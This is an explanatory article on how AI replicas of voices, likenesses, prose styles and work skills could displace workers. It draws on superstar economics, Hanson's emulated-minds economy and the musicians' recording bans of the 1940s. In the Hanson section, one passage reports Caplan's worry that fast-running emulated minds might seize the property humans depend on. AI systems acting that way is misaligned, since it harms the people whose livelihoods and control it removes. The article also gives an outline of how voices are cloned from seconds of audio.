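# Economic displacement of people by AI replicas of themselves

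## What is an AI replica of a person, and how does it differ from a recording?

An AI replica of a person is an AI system that produces new work recognisable as that person's. The term can also mean the work itself. People may recognise the person's voice, face and body, prose style or way of doing a job.

A recording repeats something the person has already done. A radio station can play a song ten thousand times, but anyone who wants a new song from the singer still has to bring the singer into the studio. With a replica, the user supplies new words or a new scene and the system generates a performance the person never gave, so the replica can take jobs the person has not yet done. *Digital Replicas* (Curren, 2023) describes an extreme case in which the makers of the war film *Finding Jack* cast James Dean in 2019, although he had died in 1955.

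Performers have long sold the reuse of their recordings in two ways. A residual is a further payment each time somebody reuses a finished work, such as when a film opens in a new market. A buyout is a single payment for all agreed future uses. For a replica, the two sides must price performances that do not exist yet. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the US screen actors' union, likens the union's replica rules to those on residuals and old clips. The employer owns the material but needs the performer's consent, and in most cases must pay again, before using it on another project. The bulletin uses the term "digital replica" only for a performer's voice or likeness. Contracts also distinguish an employment-based digital replica, which arises from a particular job, from an independently created one, which the performer may already own.

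Displacement means losing paid work, or earning less per job, because an AI system does what the person would have done. The potential loss depends partly on rent, which in economics means income above the least a person or firm would accept to supply the work. An actor who would take a role for $5,000 but receives $60,000 earns a rent of $55,000, because audiences want that particular actor. Once a replica can supply the actor's face without the actor's time, who collects the $55,000 is an open question. In the United States, the actor may have a claim through the right of publicity, which exists mainly in state law and lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

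### How developers make a replica

A voice clone needs very little speech from the person being cloned, because nearly all the data behind it comes from other people. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such system, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download. The system first turns sound into a stream of numerical codes, some carrying the content of the speech and others its acoustic detail. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then learns which codes go with which text from over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. To clone somebody, the user supplies about three seconds of that person talking. The system condenses the clip into a list of numbers describing the voice and uses them to generate codes for any new text in that voice, which a decoder converts into sound. If the user also supplies a transcript of the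 clip, the copy keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

Cloning a voice also takes only ordinary equipment. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Even in January 2024, a magician earned $150 for faking President Biden's voice for a robocall, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*).

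The film industry captures an actor's likeness with a body scan. According to Curren, scanning takes seconds, and one visual-effects company advertises copies that reproduce pores, fine wrinkles and the flow of blood under the skin. The studio can then animate the scanned figure as it likes. If the actor is dead or absent, technicians build the imagery from existing footage and photographs and lay it over a stand-in, which was the plan for Dean.

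Newer tools work from ordinary video. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of manipulated clips based on webcam footage of consenting volunteers, covers the main techniques. Face swapping puts one person's face on another's performance, lip synchronisation redraws the mouth to fit new speech, and portrait animation makes a picture of someone move. Image-to-video models generate a whole scene from a single frame. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made five-second clips this way in *DF26*, and the fastest of the three open models they used took about three minutes per clip on one data-centre chip.

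A chatbot can copy an author's prose style from instructions and a few writing samples. A more thorough method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on the author's books. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a model on authors' complete works. Training it and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the professional writers in the study would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human labour needed to turn the raw text into a publishable book.

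A skill replica copies how somebody works. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes software that collects a colleague's documents, chats and review comments, extracts evidence of what the colleague can do, how they reason and how they deal with others, and turns it into a package of instructions. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can then load the package. *mimeo* (2026) presents a similar tool that needs only a well-known expert's name and finds the expert's writings and interviews itself. Both replicas are bundles of text files, which anyone who has them can copy for free.

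### Synthetic performers and human imitators

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks human but is not recognisable as any real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, whom the company Particle6 presented at the Zurich Film Festival in September 2025. In response, SAG-AFTRA called Norwood "a character generated by a computer program" and said the program had been trained on the work of countless professional performers (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). By that account, a synthetic performer draws on many people, none of whom can recognise the character as themselves.

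Some evidence suggests that copying a real person's voice gives a better product than inventing one. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices, clones of those voices and 40 invented voices to 50 listeners. Listeners labelled 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices as human. The researchers used commercial tools from October 2024, and the gap between clones and invented voices may have closed since.

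Human sound-alikes and look-alikes, who existed long before AI, are not replicas in the sense used here. An imitator is also a worker, who must be paid and can do only one job at a time. Imitators may also be less convincing than AI replicas. In a small laboratory experiment reported in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), viewers identified real look-alikes of celebrities 95% of the time, but accepted 32% of deepfakes (manipulated videos meant to pass as genuine) of people they knew well. Many of those deepfakes came from a collection several years old.

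The comparison is more direct in prose, because Chakrabarty and colleagues tested human imitators against AI ones. Writers from leading US creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers judged these against AI excerpts. When the AI had only instructions and samples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI for 30 of the authors, trained readers chose its excerpts as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time and as better written 58% of the time. For general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%. The AI models dated from 2024, so the result probably understates what current models can do in a short passage. It does not show that a model can sustain a style over a whole novel.

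### Three routes to displacement

A person can lose work to a replica without anyone having copied them. The examples that follow are invented.

A person can lose work to a replica of herself. For example, an audiobook narrator might accept a one-time payment for the right to clone her voice, after which her publisher uses the clone for the next twelve books in the series and never hires her again.

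*Someone else's replica.* A second narrator reads the same publisher's less popular titles until the publisher licenses a clone of a film star's voice and uses it to narrate all of them. The second narrator then earns nothing, while the star earns a fee from books he would never have had time to record.

An actor makes a living presenting training videos for companies. Her main client switches to a synthetic performer, a generated presenter that resembles no particular person.

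The difference affects who benefits from a consent-and-compensation rule, a law or contract term that allows a replica only if the person copied agrees and is paid. Such a rule gives the first narrator bargaining power. It does little for the second, because the film star is the one who gives permission, and in the third case there is no identifiable person to ask. The technical standards also differ. A clone of a star has to sound like the star, or the publisher has wasted the licence fee, while the generated presenter only has to seem human enough for the client's purposes.

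### How closely replicas pass for the real person

Researchers have tested replicas for both resemblance and realism. Their experiments measure whether replicas fool people, which is not quite what an employer cares about. A publisher, for example, may tell listeners that a voice is a clone, and can regenerate a bad line until it sounds right. The results are still the best available measure of how close replicas come to meeting the two standards.

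To test how closely voice clones resemble real speakers, Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 ordinary Americans. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners who did not know that AI was involved. The median listener judged a clone and a real clip of the same speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

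Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger and harder test. They took recordings of 100 public figures from separate interviews and podcasts, cloned the voices with a newer commercial system, and gathered judgments from 1,290 listeners. Listeners matched a clone to its source 59% of the time, much less often than in Barrington's study, but they matched two genuine recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time, presumably because people sound different from one interview to the next. They judged recordings of two different speakers from the same demographic group to be the same person 26% of the time. In both studies, listeners matched clones to the speaker somewhat less often than they matched real recordings, but far more often than they matched a stranger's voice. For about a quarter of the cloned pairs in *VIPBench*, however, most listeners heard two different people. A clone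 can sound perfectly human without sounding like its source, and accent seems to be one reason for the mismatch. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like their originals and as easier to understand, which suggests that cloning removes part of what identifies the speaker.

More studies have tested realism. Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 players of an online game the same question, using speech from 138 systems. For video, Shykula and colleagues showed an estimated 118 student volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking, and 51 raters judged a sample of *BabelFake*. The video company Runway tested its own generator on 1,043 people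 for *The Turing Reel* in January 2026, using general footage that included animals and buildings. The table puts the results on one scale.

| Study | Material | AI clips accepted as genuine | Real clips accepted as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones, cleaned up | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | Synthetic speech, all systems | 29% | 64% |
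| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video of speakers | 47% | 76% |
| *BabelFake* | Best face swaps | 50% | 88% |
| Runway | General video | 44% | 58% |

Lavan's clones did best, probably because they were carefully prepared. The researchers gave the cloning tool about four minutes of each speaker, regenerated faulty sentences, and removed breaths and noise from both the real and cloned clips. A producer would take at least as much care. Müller and Choong's low overall figure combines old and new systems. For commercial systems, listeners accepted 39% of the speech as real, the same share as in Barrington's study. Müller and Choong also repeated a 2021 experiment. Listeners spotted fakes about as well as before but accepted genuine speech less often, 64% of the time compared with 73%, and this drop explains most of the narrowing in the gap between how often they accepted real and cloned speech.

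The video study by Shykula and colleagues used some AI clips generated from a written description alone and others generated from the first frame of a real person's video, which are closer to replicas. For two of the three models that produced both kinds, viewers found it harder to identify the clips based on a real frame as fake. They identified only 25% of those clips from one model, about the same as the share of real videos they wrongly called fake (24%). Viewers weren't asked whether the clips resembled anyone, so the study tested only realism.

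Sound makes it easier for viewers to tell a replica from a recording. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), 31 hearing participants judged clips with both picture and sound in person and were right 88% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that combined video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. The synthetic voice may be what gives a replica away. In *BabelFake*, raters accepted 27% of the clips made with one lip-synchronisation tool and a synthetic voice, but 67% of those made with the same tool and the person's genuine voice, though there were only 30 clips of the second kind. On those figures, a producer who pays for a real voice and replicates only the face would get a more convincing result.

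## What does the economics of superstars predict when a person can be copied?

A few performers earn many times as much as others who are nearly as good. Economists call this the superstar effect, and it happens because one seller can serve a whole market. The classic account is *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen. He observed that the market for classical music had never been larger, yet only a few hundred people worked as full-time soloists on any given instrument. The handful at the top had very large incomes, although Rosen doubted that most listeners could tell them from second-rank players in a blind hearing.

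*Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) says Rosen's explanation depends on two conditions. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent. Rosen wrote that a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". Second, one seller must be able to reach many buyers at little extra cost. With the phonograph, people who might never have heard anyone better than the best singer in their town could buy a record by Enrico Caruso.

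### Why income rises faster than talent

In Rosen's model, buyers care about quantity multiplied by quality. Each performance costs them the ticket price p plus a fixed amount s, which is mainly the value of their time and is the same whether the performance is good or bad. Buyers compare the full cost per unit of quality, (p + s)/z, where z is the quality of the performance. If all buyers are alike, performers of different quality can all find customers only if this ratio is the same for each of them. Calling the common ratio v gives the price of a performance:

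p(z) = vz − s

Suppose v is $1 and the buyer's time is worth $40. A performance of quality 50 then sells for $10 and one of quality 55 for $15. The second is 10% better but costs 50% more, because both take the same amount of the buyer's time. Nobody would attend a performance of quality 35 even if it were free.

The performer then chooses an audience size. Someone with talent q who plays to m people earns (vq − s)m − C(m), where vq − s is the ticket price and C(m) is the cost of reaching m people. She expands until reaching one more listener costs as much as the ticket brings in. A more talented performer can charge more, so she expands further. Because price and audience both rise with talent, revenue rises faster than talent does.

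How much faster revenue grows than talent depends on the cost of expansion. With v set to 1 and the buyer's time ignored, suppose first that C(m) is m²/2, so each extra listener costs noticeably more to reach than the last. Revenue then grows with the square of talent, and a performer who is 10% better earns 21% more. If C(m) is instead m^1.1/1.1, so each extra listener costs only slightly more than the last, revenue grows with the eleventh power of talent, and the performer who is 10% better earns 2.85 times as much.

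In the extreme case, reaching more people costs nothing and one performer can serve everybody, but she earns more than her costs only if she is better than her closest rival. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, points out that if several performers share the top level of talent, they undercut one another until the winner, however popular, only covers her costs.

Adler retells a proof by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot in which copying ruins the weaker of two performers without enriching the stronger. There are two buyers, and each values a performance by A at $1 and one by B at $2. Without copying, each performer serves one buyer and charges the full value. Then copying becomes free. If B charges more than $1, A can win both buyers with a low enough price, so B charges $1, serves both buyers and still earns $2, while A earns nothing. B's income is now her $1 lead over A multiplied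 by the number of buyers, and it doesn't rise because there are only two.

Buyers' fixed costs differ, contrary to the assumption so far, because some people's time is worth more and a newcomer to opera has to make an effort that a connoisseur does not. The price can then rise more and more steeply with quality, or it can flatten out towards the top, with connoisseurs going to the great talents. Which happens depends on how many buyers and performers of each kind there are. Rosen's conjecture that the price must rise more and more steeply was false. Where the price flattens out, a star can still earn far more than her rivals, but more of the difference comes from the size of her audience.

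### Fame and undiscovered talent

Adler doubts that superstars are more talented. In the theory he first proposed in 1985, people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her, which they do partly by talking to friends and reading the press. Both are easier if the artist is already popular. Among several equally good artists, one gets a few more fans by chance, other people switch to her because she has more fans, and her lead grows. One of Adler's examples is Albert Einstein, who became the symbol of genius although Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger had arguably contributed as much to physics. When Einstein arrived in New York with a Zionist delegation in 1921, thousands of Jewish New Yorkers came to the port to greet the delegation, but the newspapers reported that the crowd had come for Einstein and relativity.

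For replicas, the two theories differ most over whether a cheaper, equally good rival can take a star's audience. In Rosen's market she can do so by charging slightly less, but in Adler's she fails even at a lower price because the audience wants the performer everyone else knows. Borghans and Groot objected that would-be stars would spend so much on promotion that the gains from stardom would disappear. Adler replied that when many people have the same small chance of becoming a star, each spends little, so the one who gets lucky keeps most of the money.

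The evidence Adler reviews does not settle the matter. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records, but sales varied much less than voice quality, the opposite of what Rosen's theory implies. Critics doubt that harmonic quality is what matters in a rock singer. Income in Italian football is more skewed than talent, which fits Adler's account. The best evidence that luck matters comes from the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where organisers draw the order of performance at random. The order affects who wins, and winners go on to have more successful careers. This supports Adler's account of how fame begins, but it doesn't show that talent is irrelevant among people who never reach the final.

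A third explanation for high pay, from the economist Marko Terviö, is that the industry tries out too few newcomers. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary film industry in which each film costs $4 million to make. Nobody knows how good a newcomer is until she has appeared in a film, and then everybody knows. Talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a film's quality equals its star's talent.

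A film with an untried actor has an average quality of 50. If newcomers cannot pay for their first role, producers break even on these films when each point of quality sells for $80,000. Anyone who turns out better than 50 keeps working, and an actor with a talent of 100 can demand $4 million a film. If each newcomer could instead pay $1.5 million for her first role, producers would try more people and keep only those above 80. Average quality across all films would rise from 72 to 80, and the price of a point would fall to $50,000. The top actor would then earn $1 million a film, which means three quarters of her original pay came from a shortage of tested actors.

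Producers under-invest in newcomers because a rival can hire away anyone who succeeds. Some data fit this account. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* used four decades of performance records from one superstar profession and estimated that more than a fifth of experienced hires were worse than the average recent novice.

### What a replica changes

A star narrator can sell one recorded audiobook to a million people, but she has time to read only so many titles, so most go to other narrators. A replica removes that limit, so an additional title, like an additional copy, costs close to nothing to produce. On its own, this favours the people at the top of the field.

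The same technology also copies her rivals. In Rosen's model, when the cost of expansion falls generally, the supply of quality rises and its price, v, falls for everyone. Clement describes a related model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in which cheaper copying at first raises pay for all performers by widening the market. Further improvements in copying crowd out the least efficient performers, and eventually the star takes the whole market. These effects do not require a monopoly. Autor reports a partly similar pattern for American entertainers after television arrived.

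*The Macroeconomics of Superstars* (Korinek and Ng, 2017) models the owner of a "digital innovation", which does a fraction of the work at a fixed cost and no extra cost per copy. The owner competes with traditional firms, so she can't charge more than their costs. When the innovation saves only a little, she charges the same as their costs and keeps the whole saving. Buyers gain nothing, and workers and other suppliers lose as much as she earns. Once the saving is large enough, she earns more by cutting the price and selling more.

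The turning point depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. An innovation that saves 40% of costs then leaves the price unchanged, and its owner keeps 40% of revenue. If it saves 90%, she charges a fifth of the old price, sales rise 25-fold, and she keeps half of a revenue five times as large. The industry also needs more labour than before, because each unit takes a tenth of the work but output is 25 times as large. This helps only workers who can do the remaining tenth, and only where demand is that elastic.

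Her rent depends on keeping competitors out. Once traditional firms no longer limit the price, a second owner with an equally good innovation halves the share of revenue the two keep as rent, if each decides how much to supply. If anyone may use the innovation freely, the rent disappears and buyers get the full benefit. The power to stop others from copying a person is therefore worth as much as the rent.

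Replicas could also worsen the shortage of tested talent. If we extend Autor's example so that any producer can use a replica of the actor with a talent of 100 for free, competition pushes the price of a point of talent down to $40,000, and a film with an untried actor loses $2 million on average. Nobody has a reason to bear that loss, because even the best possible newcomer could only match the replica. The conclusion weakens if AI also makes films much cheaper, because trying out a newcomer then costs little.

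### A worked example

An example from the audiobook business, with invented numbers, shows how these forces combine. Producers make 1,000 audiobooks a year. A reading by a star narrator is worth $5,000 to a producer, and a reading by an ordinary narrator is worth $3,000. Ordinary narrators charge $2,000, the least they will accept, which leaves the producer with a gain of $1,000. The star can charge $4,000, because the producer still gains $1,000 at that price. She has time for 40 books and earns $160,000. The others read 960 books and earn $1.92 million in total.

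Now suppose the star licenses a replica. It isn't quite as good as she is, so a reading is worth $4,500, and it costs $100 to run. If nobody else has a replica, she can win all 1,000 books by charging just under $3,500 each. Producers then gain about $1,000 a book, barely more than before, and she nets about $3.4 million.

Next, ordinary narrators license replicas too. Each reading by one of these replicas is worth $2,700 to a producer. Since there are many such replicas and producers don't much mind which they use, competition pushes the price down to the running cost of $100, and the producer gains $2,600 per reading. To match that, the star has to cut her price to $1,900, and her net income falls to $1.8 million.

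Finally, suppose a second star enters the market with an equally good replica. If the two stars undercut each other, the price of both replicas falls towards $100 and the income from them falls towards zero.

| Who has a replica | Price of a star reading | Star's net income | Ordinary narrators' income | Producers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $4,000 | $160,000 | $1.92 million | $1 million |
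| One star | $3,500 | $3.4 million | $0 | $1 million |
| One star and ordinary narrators | $1,900 | $1.8 million | $0 | $2.6 million |
| Two equal stars and ordinary narrators | About $100 | About $0 | $0 | About $4.4 million |

Ordinary narrators lose all their narration income as soon as the first replica appears, and owning their own replicas does not help them. Those replicas only transfer money from the star to the producers. A good enough synthetic voice that resembles nobody would have the same effect. If such a voice were worth $2,700 a book and sold at cost, the star could charge only $1,900, even if every ordinary narrator had refused to be copied.

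When everyone has a replica, the star earns her lead over the next-best replica multiplied by the number of books, as in the two-buyer proof. In the third row, that lead is $1,800 a book. A lead of $160 a book would match the $160,000 she used to earn in person, so a star gains from a world of replicas even if she is only slightly better than the rest, but loses if she has no lead.

Her own working time loses value in every case. A reading in person is worth $500 more than one by the replica and saves the $100 running cost, so producers will pay her $600 more for it than she would net from the replica. Reading 40 books herself therefore adds $24,000 to her income in the second and third rows. In the last row, that $24,000 is her entire income, much less than she earned before anyone made replicas.

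This bleak outcome assumes that the two stars are interchangeable and compete on price, and either assumption may be wrong. If Adler is right, listeners want the narrator whom their friends also know, so an equally skilled but less famous narrator cannot take her audience however low the price. The case in the fourth row would then be rare, and fame would protect the star's income better than skill would. The two stars might also avoid a price war by each licensing a limited number of books, as the rival owners do in Korinek and Ng's model. Both would then keep some rent.

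The number of audiobooks might also grow. Many books never become audiobooks because $2,000 is too much to spend on them, and replicas could narrate these without taking work from anyone. Producers and listeners would be better off, but ordinary narrators would not get their jobs back unless some of the new titles needed a human reader.

The example also assumes the star keeps the whole fee, but in practice she has to bargain over it with whoever makes and sells the replica. The table covers only money. Adler notes that artists also enjoy practising their art, and when one stops working, nobody else gains that enjoyment.

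If two equal stars do compete away their fees, the money goes to whatever remains scarce. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) adds a third input that capital and labour both depend on and whose supply can hardly grow. As capital and labour become more productive, this bottleneck takes a growing share of income. Famous voices were such a bottleneck in audiobooks. Once many of them can be hired for $100 a book, the bottleneck may be listeners' time, the rights to popular novels, or a place on the front page of a bookshop's app.

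Work also tends to become concentrated in simulated markets staffed by AI agents. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built an artificial gig platform where agents bid for jobs or train to improve their skills, and clients choose by reputation and price. Unlike a human freelancer, an agent can hold several jobs at once. The more jobs each agent could hold, the more of the work went to those with the best reputations.

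Markets with more types of job were less concentrated. Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. In markets of 100 agents following random strategies, it was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64, because different agents could lead in different niches. By analogy, it would be harder for a star narrator's replica to take over a market if thrillers, poetry and children's books each needed a different voice.

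When Chiu and colleagues replaced the random agents with language models, one won the most work by bidding aggressively, at an average of 55% of the client's posted budget. Publishing the winning bids made the agents undercut each other persistently and spend less time on training. These agents were not replicas of people, and the platform is deliberately simple, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect in a real market.

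### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the American economist Robin Hanson considered an extreme case of copying. He imagined computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to respond to any situation as the person would. He called them uploads, and later emulations, or "ems". An em could do all the work its original could do, and anyone with the file and a computer could make another.

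Hanson's argument starts with an em who is a contract lawyer and an investor who offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to support itself, so she agrees if she thinks it can earn enough for the minimum standard of living that would make its life worth living. The copy can also borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, further copies are worth making, and each one adds to the supply of lawyers.

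A few such people are enough to change the whole profession. Wages for contract lawyers fall nearly to the lowest wage that any single capable em will accept. Most other lawyers lose their work even though the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same woman. Investors speed this up by lending to the people most willing to work hard for little pay. Trades in which no em has experience change more slowly, because someone must first pay to train an em.

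Hanson told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would equal the cost of the computer hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two suitable ems to compete for the job. With many copies, the training cost per copy almost vanishes. For example, $100,000 of training spread over a million copies is ten cents each. The last term matters most for superstars, because it takes only two equally good candidates to remove the rent, as in the last row of the audiobook table. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced by Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would lose most of the extra pay that smarter or healthier workers earn today.

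Very few people would supply this workforce. In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In his later book he expected between a few hundred and a thousand originals, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, each the source of a clan of billions or more. The original of such a clan would have enormous influence, but no member would earn a high wage.

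Hanson thinks most humans could still do well, because total wealth would grow very fast and humans would own most of it at the start. Someone with shares in the firms that lend to ems could stop working and get steadily richer, but someone who owned nothing but the ability to work would be in trouble. In 1994 he advised readers to save more and diversify their assets, and politicians to tax ems and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology.

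The economist Bryan Caplan disputed much of this in a review for Econlib (2016). He argued that employers would copy only a tiny sample of humanity and would pick docile workaholics, so Hanson cannot infer how ems would live from how ordinary people behave. Caplan also rejected Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month, arguing that zoning laws, scarce resources and any task that ems did badly would slow its growth.

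Neither point does much to weaken the argument about wages. A docile workforce would accept less pay, and bottlenecks would slow the fall in wages without removing the competition that causes it. Caplan has accepted this argument. In a separate Econlib post, he reported that he and Hanson nearly agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, while humans would still consume far more than subsistence.

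Caplan's more troubling objection is that ems might seize the property whose income humans would depend on. Because ems would run much faster than people, they would live through thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%. Hanson answers that ems would hesitate to wreck the legal and financial system humans use because they would rely on it too.

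A commenter on Caplan's review asked why anyone would keep an em running after it had finished a task. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers keep learning useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. This limits what copying can do, because a copy starts with everything the original knew on the day of copying but then has to learn about its own clients. An employee with years of such knowledge isn't interchangeable with a new copy of someone brilliant.

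Hanson's lawyer example makes a fall in average wages seem more certain than it is. Total wages equal total output multiplied by the share that goes to workers. Full automation would shrink that share but increase output, and economic theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise at first, while machines make human workers more productive, and fall later as machines take over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that if AI could do any human job, technical progress might hold wages up for a while, but land and energy would eventually limit growth, and human wages would then probably fall below subsistence.

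Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Hanson expected emulation to arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. But much of his reasoning requires only a cheap copy of a productive worker, and in one respect it fits today's replicas better than ems. A voice clone has no minimum standard of living, so its price can fall to the cost of running the software. The important figure is then the lowest fee that any suitable person will accept for being copied. If a publisher thinks a hundred ordinary narrators sound equally good, it needs only one to accept a cheap buyout, even if the other ninety-nine refuse.

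Hanson's result assumes that the originals haven't organised. He noted that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up, and governments could set a minimum wage for ems. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* he objects that a wage above cost tempts people to cheat. If an em costs $10 a year to create and earns $100, many people will run hidden copies and keep the difference. The star narrator faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since her replica rents for $3,500 a book and an unlicensed clone of her voice would cost about $100 to run.

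## What happened when recording and television first copied performers?

A century ago, musicians faced a simpler version of the narrator's problem. Recording and broadcasting let one performance reach audiences that had once required thousands of performances, which is the change Rosen's model describes. AI replicas are only a few years old, so the best available test of the theory is what happened to performers' jobs and pay during that earlier change.

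### Sound film and the theatre orchestras

In 1926 American theatres employed 22,000 musicians to accompany silent films, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). They made up nearly a fifth of their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which played a record in time with the film.

A theatre with 15 musicians on the average wage of $60 a week spent $46,800 a year on them. Sound equipment for a large theatre cost at most $15,000, plus running costs. By 1930 fewer than 14,000 theatre musicians had work, and the number later settled at around 5,000. Recording the new soundtracks created only about 200 jobs, which paid $500 a week and went only to the best players. Their combined pay was about $100,000 a week, whereas theatre musicians had earned almost $1 million a week as late as 1929.

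The Depression makes it hard to say how many of the later losses were due to sound film, but theatres clearly no longer needed orchestras. In 1931 the union's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that a strike could not close a single theatre.

Some union branches had wanted musicians to stop recording for films altogether. Weber refused, partly because he expected the studios to offer good players guaranteed salaries to leave the union. Instead, he spent nearly $1 million on a publicity campaign. More than three million people sent in coupons supporting live music, but the theatres kept replacing their orchestras.

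### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

Radio stations then began to fill their schedules with records. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes James Petrillo, who became president of the musicians' union in 1940, complaining that in no other trade did "the workman create the machine which destroys him". This was true of musicians as a group but less true of individuals, because players good enough to make records earned money from them, while much of the lost work belonged to people who had never made one.

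The law did little to help musicians. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers a right over mechanical copies of their music but gave performers none, as the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022) explains in its own history. Some records carried the label "Home Use Only", but in 1940 the courts held that performers' rights in a record ended once somebody bought it. Radio stations could then play the record as often as they liked, though musicians could still refuse to make new ones.

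A refusal to record works only if nearly everybody joins in, because employers can hire those who don't. A publisher likewise needs just one cheap narrator to accept a buyout. Petrillo had already brought the star soloists into his union from another one, and the Boston Symphony Orchestra joined in November 1942 after decades of resistance. Anyone who broke a ban risked expulsion, and expelled musicians could not play in the unionised venues where most professionals earned most of their income. The British musicians' union helped by blocking exports of records to the United States.

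The ban began on August 1, 1942. Record companies sold stockpiled recordings and reissued old ones. They also recorded singers with choirs instead of orchestras, until Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop. A wartime shortage of shellac, the raw material for records, was limiting output anyway, so the companies were in no hurry to settle. The public was hostile, and 73% of people in a Gallup poll wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo.

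Decca, which had fewer recordings in reserve than its larger rivals, settled first, in September 1943, and was soon recording almost all the new songs. RCA Victor and Columbia held out longer. Then the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and other artists seemed likely to follow. The two companies accepted the union's terms in November 1944, a month after Petrillo turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

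### How the musicians' fund collected and spent its money

About 600 companies eventually signed contracts to pay the union a fee on each record made with its members. According to Leiter, the fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record. For more expensive records, it was 2.5% of the price. Companies that rented music recordings to radio stations paid 3% of their rental revenue. The union could inspect the companies' accounts.

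The union put the fees into a single fund and began spending it in February 1947. In the first round, each local branch received $10.43 per member, except that the three largest branches received only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. The branches used the money to hire their own members for free concerts in schools, veterans' hospitals and other public places. The national union approved each programme first.

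By 1950 the union had collected $4.5 million and spent almost all of it on nearly 19,000 performances. Mars reports that the fund paid wages to 45,000 musicians, which works out at about $100 each.

A musician who played on a hit record received a fee for the session but no share of what the companies paid into the fund for that record. She got money from the fund only if her branch hired her for a concert, and members who had never recorded had the same chance of being hired. The companies had objected that they should not have to support musicians they had never employed. But musicians who never recorded had also lost work to recordings, and they would have received nothing if the money had gone only to those who recorded. The money did not always reach those who needed it most, and some members complained that branches gave the concerts to favourites instead of the unemployed.

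The fund also did little to bring back jobs in radio. Households bought about 80% of records and jukebox operators 19%, while radio stations, Petrillo's main target, bought only 1%. The fee on a $2 record was five cents, however many times a station played it. Record prices didn't rise after the settlement, Leiter notes, so stations had no new reason to hire a band. A fee for each broadcast might have encouraged them to do so.

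In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made it illegal for employers to pay into a fund that a union alone controlled. Petrillo called a second ban, which lasted for most of 1948 and ended when the companies agreed to pay into a similar fund run by an independent trustee. This fund could also hire musicians who didn't belong to the union. Its annual spending on concerts grew from $900,000 in 1950 to about $6.2 million for the year ending June 1959, according to Variety (1958).

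As the fund grew, Hollywood's recording musicians became angry that money from their work was used to compensate people displaced by recordings. A group of them sued Petrillo's union for $15 million and founded a rival one, according to Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). Time reported that Hollywood's film musicians voted 580 to 484 for the rival to represent them.

### Why actors wanted residuals

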